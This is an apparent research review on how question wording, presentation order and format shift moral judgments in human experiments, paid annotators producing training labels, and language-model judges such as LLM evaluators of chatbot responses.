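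Framing effects are distinct from priming, the once-popular idea that small features of people's surroundings, such as a dirty desk, can greatly change their moral judgments. The Experimental Philosophy Blog argues that priming effects are not real and that we should therefore stop grouping framing with them. If so, someone who collects judgments should worry more about how they ask a question than about where people answer it.

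### How many people would change their answer

Most of these experiments showed each person only one wording, so, as with the order experiments, the difference between groups gives only the minimum share of people whose answer would change. The true share could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 60% of one group accept an act under the first wording and 40% of the other group accept it under the second. The difference is only 20 points, but everyone's answer could depend on the wording if 60% of people would accept the act only under the first wording and the other 40% only under the second.

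To find out, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), and concluded that their results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. Nineteen of the articles in the meta-analysis also used this design, with a pooled d of 0.67. This d divides the average change by the spread of individual changes, so it is a different measure from the 0.50 above. As McDonald and colleagues warn, the higher value doesn't mean that framing effects are stronger within individuals.

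Showing people both versions can hide a framing effect, because those who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent. Even so, when 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale in the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), they gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of pairs. That figure includes differences of a single point, and the average gap was only about one point. Some of the inconsistency is probably also noise, because participants in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) changed 49% of their ratings, and moved 14% across the midpoint, when they judged the same dilemmas a week later.

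The participants in *Fallible but improvable* then judged the cases again. Those who again saw the cases on separate screens gave matching ratings to 38% of the pairs they had rated inconsistently, compared with 52% for those who saw both cases on one screen. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent made no clear further difference, and many people did not correct inconsistencies they had acknowledged.

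Putting cases side by side thus makes people more consistent, but it can also change which act they think is worse.

### Rating, choosing and matching

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of this. Its six studies, with 719 participants, tested whether moral judgments stay the same when they are elicited in different ways, a property called procedure invariance. The studies compared killing a person directly to save many others with causing a death indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. People who judge by the number of lives saved should prefer the direct killing, and people most troubled by the violence should prefer the indirect one.

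An earlier poster on the same project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* by Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023), describes a study of 305 people that used six such pairs. The direct killing was extremely violent and saved 100 people, while the indirect killing saved five. Some participants rated only one kind of act, and others rated both acts in each pair on the same page. Higher ratings mean participants considered the act more right.

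| Act | Mean rating when seen alone | Mean rating when seen side by side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct killing that saves 100 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Indirect killing that saves five | 1.32 | 0.50 |

When each person saw only one kind of act, the indirect killing received much higher ratings than the direct one. When people saw both side by side, they rated the direct killing higher, but by less than a tenth of a point. The change between the two conditions is statistically significant, but "reversal" seems a strong word for these figures because a clear preference mostly disappeared and no clear opposite preference replaced it. The 2024 article reports the same reversal when the same people judged the acts both separately and together.

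A likely explanation, familiar from research on consumer choice, is that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. A violent killing is disturbing on its own, but 100 lives may not seem like an especially large number until people compare it with five.

Landy and colleagues found larger reversals with a method called matching. Participants saw the same two acts, but with the number of lives saved missing for one of them, and filled in the number that would make the acts equally right. If someone answers that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five, that implies they would prefer a direct killing that saves 100 to the indirect one. Matching implied a preference for the direct killing in 92% of pairs, compared with 60% when other participants chose the more right act. In a separate comparison, the figures were 93% for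 matching and 53% for rating. When 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, matching favored the direct killing in 86% of pairs, while choosing favored it in 54% and rating in 52%.

Choosing and rating therefore gave almost the same results, while matching gave different ones. Asking for a number also changed judgments of a single act. When asked directly whether killing one person to save 50 was right, people said yes in an average of 4.0 out of six scenarios. Others stated the minimum number of lives saved that would make the killing right, and their answers implied a yes in an average of 5.6 scenarios.

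Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) extended this to the language of rules in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?* They asked 115 people which of the two acts they more strongly believed to be forbidden, permissible or required, and the answers reversed between matching and the other tasks. They regard matching as more reflective, so they take the results as evidence that reflection makes people more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with the total number of lives saved. But a blank space for a number also draws attention to numbers and suggests that some number would be enough. Matching might therefore change what people think about without making them think harder, much as Slovic suggested that setting a price draws attention to amounts of money.

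The pattern extends beyond killings. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked 500 people about pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for quality of life. Participants gave more priority to effectiveness in matching tasks than in choice or rating tasks, and more when they saw the treatments together than when they saw them in sequence.

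These results suggest that whether people see the alternatives may matter more to a developer collecting feedback than whether they rate or choose. The participants whose ratings agreed with other people's choices had rated both acts in each pair. A worker who scores one chatbot answer at a time is more like the participants who saw only one kind of act. If the pattern carries over to chatbot answers, single ratings would give more weight to faults that stand out on their own, such as an insulting phrase, while comparisons would give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge without a reference point, such as thoroughness. A dataset that combined the two formats might then contain conflicting rankings. These studies did not use chatbot answers, so this is only a hypothesis, but a developer could test it cheaply by collecting both kinds of judgment on the same answers.

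Comparisons make people more consistent, but they aren't clearly the better format. When participants in Barak Corren (2016) considered two trolley problems together, they abandoned the distinction between intended and incidental harm on which the Doctrine of Double Effect rests. Some approved of acting in both cases and others rejected it in both, so comparing cases may also polarize a group. Anyone extracting principles from such judgments would probably find less support for the doctrine than if people had considered each case alone.

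### When the wording carries information

The two wordings of the disease problem may mean different things to readers, although I have so far assumed that they don't. Mandel suggests that people read "200" as "at least 200". The certain program then saves 200 people or more, while the gamble saves 200 on average. If people also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the certain program saves at most 200. The gamble leaves less room for such readings, because either everyone lives or everyone dies. Someone who only wants to save as many lives as possible should then choose the certain program under the first wording and the gamble under the second, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did.

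If Mandel is right, the effect should shrink when the question says "exactly 200", and anyone drafting such questions can easily add the word.

A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's Daily Nous post similarly suggested that describing the result in the shark case as a killing may hint that the man intends to kill, and that such intentions usually accompany bad actions. Horvath and Wiegmann reply that nothing in the story suggests such an intention, so participants who inferred it would be misreading the case. But they accept that a habit of noticing such hints may be useful in general and mislead people only in certain cases.

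McDonald and colleagues cite Mandel among the critics who argue that supposedly equivalent descriptions convey different information. They answer that critics need to make this argument case by case, that it would not change the measured effects, and that truly equivalent descriptions would still reveal unreliability. I agree, but the disease problem is one of those cases and accounts for most of their data, so if Mandel's objection succeeds there, it affects how we should interpret most of the evidence.

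The two wordings produce different labels even if every respondent is rational, so a developer has a problem either way. The remedy depends on why the labels differ. If people read the wordings as different questions, averaging their answers makes little sense, and the developer should write a clearer question.

### What framing effects imply about reliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects undermine moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. An act cannot be wrong under one description and not wrong under an equivalent one, so anyone whose verdict changes with the description must be mistaken at least once. Because framing effects occur in many circumstances and we ought to know this, he concludes that our moral intuitions need independent support in those circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong is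 also an author of the meta-analysis and of both studies with Rehren, which means that much of the evidence comes from one side of the dispute.

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replies that the existence of framing effects is not enough to show that moral intuitions are unreliable, since we trust our eyesight even though it is sometimes wrong. Demaree-Cotton argues that reliability depends on how likely it is that framing determined a given judgment, and Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable chance of error is 45%. Demaree-Cotton estimates this likelihood from the difference between groups. In one study, people judged a seller who lied about a used car. When they considered a lie to a stranger first, 88% thought that lying to a friend was worse, compared with 66% when they considered the friend first. Demaree-Cotton takes this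 to mean that order determined 22% of these judgments.

The 30 statistically significant effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey changed about 20% of judgments on average, so about 80% would have stayed the same. Demaree-Cotton suggests that this is reliable enough for a belief to be justified until there is evidence against it. Most of the studies also used strange dilemmas with no obvious answer, and research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes.

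McDonald and colleagues object to treating a difference between groups as the probability that framing determined someone's judgment. The difference is only the minimum for that probability. In the used-car study, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 46%, so Demaree-Cotton's 80% is the highest figure the data allow. It also measures stability rather than accuracy, since someone who gives the same answer under both framings could be wrong both times.

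McDonald and colleagues' pooled effect of 0.50 corresponds to a difference of about 20 percentage points, the same as Demaree-Cotton's average, and their corrected effect corresponds to only about nine points. They still say that their meta-analysis shows moral intuitions to be less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. They and Demaree-Cotton disagree more about what such a difference means than about its size.

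They also rely on largely different evidence. Most of the effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey involve order, and the four that involve wording all compare a character called "you" with one called John or Jim. Demaree-Cotton thinks this difference may be morally relevant, and Horvath and Wiegmann's result suggests that the effect may not be real. The survey leaves out the disease problem because participants say which program they favor, not which is morally right. By Demaree-Cotton's method, the original disease problem would have a stability of only 50%.

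Demaree-Cotton raises two further difficulties. First, several framings may affect a real judgment at once. If three framings each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgment, only 51% of judgments would be unaffected. In 2014 Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how framings combine. Second, an average of 20% could mean that everyone is susceptible some of the time, or that a fifth of people are susceptible all of the time. Demaree-Cotton suspects the truth is somewhere in between. A developer could try to screen out a susceptible minority, but that wouldn't help if everyone were occasionally susceptible.

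Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing may change how strong people's intuitions are even if they mostly keep the same ones, and that this is a problem for moral philosophy in its own right. Demaree-Cotton's method counts only changes of verdict, so it would miss someone who moved from strongly to slightly disapproving. A developer who collects ratings would record that shift, but one who records only which response wins would miss it unless it changed the winner.

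McDonald and colleagues point out that how much unreliability is acceptable also depends on the stakes. An error rate that does little harm in thought experiments might be intolerable in jury verdicts.

In their Daily Nous post, Horvath and Wiegmann report that framing affected both moral philosophers and laypeople in the combined results from all five scenarios. The effect looked smaller among the philosophers, as intuitionists might hope, but the difference was not statistically significant. By their stricter test, the only individual scenario in which framing affected the philosophers was the one based on the disease problem, which fits Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results. In the shark scenario, framing affected only the laypeople. This may be a benefit of expertise, but Horvath and Wiegmann conceded in reply to a reader that the apparent advantage would not survive a correction for the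 number of tests. They think philosophers may be better at resisting particular framings, but doubt that anyone could work out which ones without experiments.

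## Order and wording effects among paid annotators

Annotators who produce training data often judge hundreds of items in a row, usually tweets, translations or chatbot answers rather than trolley cases. Over a long sequence, they can get tired, learn the task, grow used to the material or carry a judgment over from one item to the next. Most experiments on order in paid annotation use hate speech, which at least calls for a value judgment. Researchers know much less about order effects in comparisons of chatbot responses.

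### Drift over a batch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked for drift in the labels of 908 American workers from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Each worker read a batch of 50 tweets, from a total of 3,000, and labeled each one for hate speech and for offensive language. About 15 workers labeled each batch, three in each of five screen layouts.

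The share of tweets labeled hateful or offensive fell over the course of a batch, although the random order should have kept it about the same throughout. Annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. These changes are small, given that annotators called about 30% of all tweets hateful and 56% offensive.

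The main weakness of the study is that the researchers shuffled each batch only once, so every annotator saw a given tweet in the same place. Early and late labels therefore come from different tweets, and if slightly milder tweets happened to land near the end, the result would look just like drift. The significance tests probably understate this risk. The published standard errors match what 44,550 independent labels would give, but each tweet received about 15 of those labels, all at the same position. If a third of the variation in labels came from differences between tweets, which is plausible for this task, the standard errors would more than double. The decline in offensive labels would still be statistically significant, but the decline in hate speech labels would not.

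The fixed order also makes it impossible to separate fatigue from context. A study could isolate fatigue by showing a tweet early to some annotators and late to others, and context by showing it in the same position but after different tweets. Here the fiftieth tweet always followed the same 49. Beck and colleagues lean toward fatigue or boredom, partly because the differences between layouts don't fit any theory of context. But getting used to unpleasant tweets would also make people less likely to object to them.

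In two of the layouts, annotators went through all 50 tweets for one question and then again for the other. This allows a rough check for fatigue, which should be most visible in the second pass. For hate speech, the decline over the second pass was the steepest of any layout, at nearly six points, but for offensive language it was less than one point and not statistically significant.

Results from smaller studies of drift conflict. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, over roughly two months. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of identical labels, which may mean they had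 stopped thinking about each tweet.

But the later batches coincided with university deadlines, and the students spread their work on them over more days. Agreement was nearly perfect (98) on tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other, and 65 on tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues treat the time between labels as the best predictor of agreement. The high agreement within a minute might also mean that the students sometimes worked together, in which case the early batches would overstate their independent agreement.

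In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of a rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. The items came in random order, with 80 hidden repeats. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. The second annotator's rate was flat within each of two batches but rose between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% for one group of items. This annotator labeled the batches on different days, so the change of day seems to have mattered more than time on task.

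Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual crowd workers through sessions of 200 images. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Two others changed gradually even though they passed the attention checks. These workers were chosen because they drifted, so they show that drift can happen but not how common it is.

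### How the layout of the questions changes labels and models

The tweet labels in the 2024 study came from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which tested how screen layout affects labels and the models trained on them. Annotators received one of five layouts at random, and all could consult the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language.

| Layout | Offensive | Hateful |
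| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Putting both questions on one screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators may have applied fewer labels because a checkbox is easier to overlook than a direct question.

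The order of the two questions made less difference. With two screens per tweet, annotators called 29.6% of tweets hateful when the hate speech question came first and 28.2% when it came second. Question order had its largest effect on offensive language: the share of tweets labeled offensive fell from 59.0% to 54.4% when annotators judged all 50 tweets for hate speech first.

An earlier study by the same group, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), found a much larger gap. Kern and colleagues report that its annotators called 46.6% of tweets hateful when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Question order may not explain the whole gap, because the two orders also had different rules for when the second question appeared. According to slides on the study, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*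 (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), annotators who started with hate speech saw the offensive language question only if they had answered no, while those who started with offensive language saw the hate speech question only if they had answered yes.

Anyone in the second group who thought a tweet was hateful but not offensive therefore had no way to say so. An annotator in a hurry could also skip the second question by answering yes to hate speech in one version, or no to offensive language in the other, and both habits would widen the gap. In the later experiment, everyone had to answer both questions, and the gap shrank from 7.3 points to less than two. The two studies used different tweets, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the original gap may have come from the skipping rule.

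Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout. Each classifier was based on BERT, a language model often used to sort text into categories. The five training sets contained the same 2,250 tweets and differed only in who had labeled them and how. The researchers measured how closely the classifiers' predictions agreed on new tweets, using a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

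For offensive language, the four classifiers trained on split-screen labels agreed closely, at 0.86 to 0.90, while the one trained on one-screen labels agreed with them less, at 0.68 to 0.75. Each classifier learned from different annotators, so the agreement among the first four roughly shows how much disagreement comes from changing the annotators alone. The one-screen classifier differed by more than that, so the layout probably influenced what it learned. Classifiers trained on opposite question orders agreed at about 0.87, so reversing the order did not have this effect. For hate speech, no layout stood out.

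The one-screen classifier was also the least accurate on offensive language, at 77% compared with 79% to 80% for the others, with offensive and inoffensive tweets weighted equally. It did worst even on test labels from its own layout, which suggests that the one-screen labels were noisier and not just stricter. This is some evidence that how annotators are asked for labels can change what a model learns, although the model here classifies tweets and is not a reward model.

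### How one item affects the next

Drift is gradual, but an annotator can also react to the previous item. In a *contrast effect*, an item seems better after a bad one and worse after a good one. In *assimilation*, the judgment moves toward the previous one, perhaps because the annotator starts from the previous score and adjusts too little.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for both in existing datasets by testing whether each answer depended on the answer before it:

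answer = β0 + β1 × (previous answer) + β2 × (correct answer) + error

The correct answer usually came from experts. An annotator who considered only the current item would have a β1 of zero. A positive β1 suggests assimilation. A negative β1 suggests contrast, but it could also reflect the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who has just answered "true" feels that a "false" is due. The formula can't be used to distinguish contrast from the gambler's fallacy.

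Two of the datasets consisted of questions with two possible answers. In the first, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the second, which of two events happened first. Among reasonably accurate workers, β1 was −0.17 for the first dataset and −0.57 for the second, in a version of the formula that predicts the odds of an answer. With a β1 of −0.57, a worker with a 50% chance of choosing an answer after the opposite one would have a 36% chance of choosing it after the same one. For the first dataset, that chance would be 46%.

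By contrast, ratings of machine translations on a 100-point scale moved toward the previous score. Among good workers, β1 was only 0.03, meaning that a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations. Among workers whose data had failed quality checks, it was 0.19. For good workers, the effect shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that these workers were still working out how to use the scale at first. If so, a longer session can reduce this order effect even while fatigue increases another.

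Averaging over more workers removed only part of the bias. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a high-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than translations that followed a low-scoring one. With 15 workers, the difference was still 0.12, because all of them saw the translations in the same order. If each worker had seen a different random order, these effects would have tended to cancel out. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could raise a translation system's score by always placing its output after a good translation.

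In a fourth dataset, workers rated the emotions in news headlines, and the good workers showed no clear effect. They gave six other ratings between two ratings of the same emotion, which may have interrupted the carryover. An unrelated item may have done the same in one of the trolley experiments.

These tasks mostly have correct answers, so they provide little evidence about value judgments. In the more relevant 2022 tweet study, Eckman and colleagues report that annotators called a group of moderately hateful tweets hate speech 51% of the time after reading milder tweets, but only 33% after reading worse ones. The result is preliminary, but this 18-point contrast effect is several times larger than the drift across a whole batch in the later study. The effect came from ordering the tweets by severity, so shuffling them would presumably make it less consistent.

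*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) includes a similar account from one annotator, who felt that after several subjective texts in a row they had begun looking for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective. This is a recollection, not a measurement.

The direction of these effects is hard to predict. Verdicts on trolley cases mostly moved toward the previous verdict, whereas judgments of tweets, and of the shipwrecked sailors in Troop and Lagnado's study, moved away from the previous judgment. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) cites studies that found contrast and assimilation in sports judging, and others that found negative correlations between successive court decisions and between successive loan reviews. To correct for the previous item, a developer would therefore have to measure its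 effect on the specific task rather than subtract a standard amount.

### Comparisons of chatbot responses

Datasets in which paid annotators choose between chatbot responses are the closest to value learning, but most allow a check only for position bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. The second response won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first 36.5%, with the rest tied after averaging. Annotators may have favored the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The same annotators had rated each response separately before comparing them, and those ratings favored the second response by a similar margin. This is consistent with the second responses being slightly better, but if annotators also rated them second, the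 same bias could have affected both tasks.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues' *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, had an average preference of almost exactly zero on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). A strong general preference for one side is therefore unlikely, unless an imbalance in quality happened to hide it. Annotators may still favor the first response on some kinds of prompt and the second on others. Their average preference leaned slightly toward the first response on coding questions and slightly toward the second in the other categories. To measure position bias directly, the developer would have to show the same pair in both orders.

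In both datasets, a filter also kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. This removes careless answers, but not a bias that all the annotators share.

There is less evidence on wording. Besides the pair of nuclear reactor requests, Ghafouri and colleagues examined two other pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. But three pairs are very few, and nobody in that dataset rated exactly the same prompt twice, so it doesn't show how much ratings vary when the wording stays the same. That variation can be considerable. In PRISM, another feedback dataset, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

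Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissiveness. The scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They propose testing whether annotators' preferences change with presentation order, but did not run such a test. Most widely used datasets lack the repeated items that such checks need.

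No published study appears to have randomized the order in which annotators see value-laden comparisons and then measured how their choices change. Wu's choice-blindness experiment tested whether people notice a swapped response, not whether order affects their choices. The tweet studies are an imperfect guide to how order affects comparisons. An annotator who becomes more lenient over an afternoon will call fewer tweets hateful, but in a comparison the leniency benefits both responses and may not change the winner. The danger is a change in what the annotator values, such as a tired person starting to prefer the shorter response.

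In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize one such change: annotators under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. Their evidence for the strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they say there is no direct evidence yet that the strain alters preference labels.

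Their calculations, which use illustrative numbers rather than estimates, show why a shared change of this kind would matter. Suppose two responses are otherwise equally likely to win, a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating response. That response would then win 53% of comparisons instead of 50%, and its Bradley–Terry score would rise by about 0.12 relative to the other. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

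Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to check whether annotators' preferences change during sessions and as the share of distressing prompts rises. Their hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes. The most direct test is whether the preference for validation grows with exposure, but this requires companies' private records of who labeled what and when. The pilot they designed would instead compare three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3, on 200 prompts to see whether software can reliably measure validation and related features of the responses. Even if it can, the pilot could not show that the annotators' state caused any differences between the stages.

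## Order and wording effects in model judgments

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. That text includes the instructions, the case, the answer options in their printed order, and everything the model has already written in the conversation. Training can make a model less sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

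Developers can rule out case-order effects in a model's judgments by putting each case into a new conversation. This is a practical advantage over human annotators, who may still be influenced by the cases they have already read. Position bias and framing effects can still occur, because even a single question has a wording and lists one option before the other.

### Several cases in one conversation

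Developers often put many items into one prompt to avoid sending the same instructions with each item. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how this affects individual verdicts. Five open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Regrouping the same items into new batches changed 11–22% of decisions about whether a social media comment was harmful or a student's short answer was correct. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than when the items were renamed or the instructions reworded. With four larger models (14 to 32 billion parameters), regrouping changed 6–15% of decisions.

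These changes barely affected overall accuracy, because some items moved up while others moved down. But they were partly systematic, since a majority vote over 15 random batches still differed from the model's verdict on the item alone in 8–18% of cases. Both the neighboring texts and the model's own earlier verdicts contributed. Swapping in the verdicts from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and swapping in the texts changed 9–26%. On star ratings of reviews, where the right answer is usually obvious, new batches changed only 3–4% of decisions. Value judgments presumably resemble the harm task more than they resemble star ratings.

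Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found that AI judges were more likely to accept a research proposal right after rejecting one than right after accepting one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted or rejected the same 30 proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Part of this gap arises because accepted proposals tend to be better, which leaves the other 29 slightly weaker on average. That could explain at most about 3.4 of the 6.4 points, and the effect remains for all three judges in a statistical analysis that accounts for each proposal's quality. The crowd workers in Mathur and colleagues' data similarly tended to alternate on questions with two possible answers.

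*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested how a single earlier answer affects a model's next one. Armstrong planted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's previous answer, for example to whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about chess. The two conversations differed by one token. In tests of 22 open-weight models on 3,600 question pairs, the planted answer shifted the next one, toward the same answer for some pairs and away from it for others. Each model seems to store the answer as a single pattern in its internal activity, since removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect. How models use the pattern is less stable. In one version of Qwen3-4B, changing only the opening instructions reversed the pattern's effect on the next answer.

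Most of Armstrong's questions were not moral, and the model would not have given some of the planted answers itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence that carryover from a model's own answers exists than of how large it would be in moral cases.

### Position bias in LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that compares or rates responses in place of a person. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them in about 541,000 judgments. To measure position bias, they showed each judge pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons, in both orders. A judge with no position bias would pick the first response half the time. The table shows how far ten of the judges were from 50%.

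| Judge | Released | Position bias (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 12.5 |
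| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 19.2 |

The median position bias across all 21 judges was fairly small, at 4.5 points. However, the two most biased judges were also among the most repeatable. They gave nearly the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues reran the same comparisons, so repeating a question does not test for position bias.

Opposite biases on different pairs can also cancel out in these averages. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instead counts how often judges gave inconsistent verdicts when the two responses were swapped, using 1,120 pairs. The rate was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 76% for Llama 3 8B. All three are small models, and some of these inconsistencies may be ordinary noise.

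Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks unremarkable in the table, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model had a strong bias when comparing summaries of news articles. Its verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose the summary shown second in both orders, and in only one did it choose the summary shown first in both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in just 142 comparisons, with a much weaker lean toward the second summary. A developer would therefore need to measure a judge's position bias on the task at hand rather than look it up.

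### What a "yes" measures

Researchers who survey models about ethics often ask yes-or-no questions. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that each answer combines a verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's position in the prompt. If a model answers "no" both when asked whether it approves of an act and when asked whether it opposes the act, any of the three could be the cause.

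Huang separated them using 20 established moral dilemmas (18 in the main analysis) and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with various reasoning settings. There were 1.35 million trials, each in a new conversation. In every dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for a greater good. Let p₊ be how often a model endorses that option when doing so requires a "yes", and p₋ how often it endorses it when doing so requires a "no". Then:

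stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

A coherent model has a bias of 0, while a model that answered "no" to everything would have a bias of −1 and a stance of 0. Huang measured the bias with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two biases is the effect of the word itself, and half the difference is the effect of its position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, at −0.91 with "yes" printed first. A lean toward the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a lean toward whichever word came last accounted for −0.21. This implies a bias of about −0.49 with "no" printed first.

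Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. This isolated a preference for affirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. Sonnet 4.5 had no clear preference of this kind. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the strongest, at +0.42, although its ordinary yes-no bias was only −0.08. A bias against the word "yes" probably offset its preference for affirming. An audit that only compared "approve" questions with "oppose" questions would rank Luna among the best of these models and miss its largest bias.

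The models also rated both options on numerical scales, in 24 formats, and these ratings were far more consistent than the yes-or-no answers. Bias was greatest on dilemmas where the ratings of the two options were nearly equal. A model can therefore look unbiased because it rated the options nearly equally in only a few dilemmas. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning rated them nearly equally in 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias toward either word. This is better evidence of robustness than the low bias of Gemini 3 Flash, which had only three such dilemmas. These results come from 18 familiar dilemmas, so the exact figures could differ on others.

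Large biases may not be typical. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that answer order and labels had mostly small effects in six models. The exception was GPT-5-mini, whose answers to yes-or-no questions shifted by up to 23 percentage points when the order of the options changed.

### Negated questions

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that a person in each of 14 dilemmas "should" do something and, separately, that the person "should not". In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. Elkins and Chun counted both agreeing that he should rob it and disagreeing that he should not as support for the robbery.

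| Models | Support for the act, "should" | Support for the act, "should not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese commercial models | 37% | 21% |

The small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, disagreed with both statements about three-quarters of the time. This can seem like a reversal, but they may have ignored the word "not" or had a habit of disagreeing, and neither would be a change in their position on robbery. Someone could also reject both statements by holding that the act is permissible but not required, though human coders found only one such answer among 198 responses.

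Those coders also found that 39 of 102 responses counted as support did not support the act, and in 25 of those 39 the model's stated reasons opposed it. Averaged over all 16 models, support rises from about 28% to 42% on the agree-or-disagree measure when the question contains "not", but falls from 34% to 26% in estimates based on the human coding. The coded sample was small, but this discrepancy is a good reason not to take the headline swings literally. The response format may have increased the discrepancy, because models had to answer before giving reasons.

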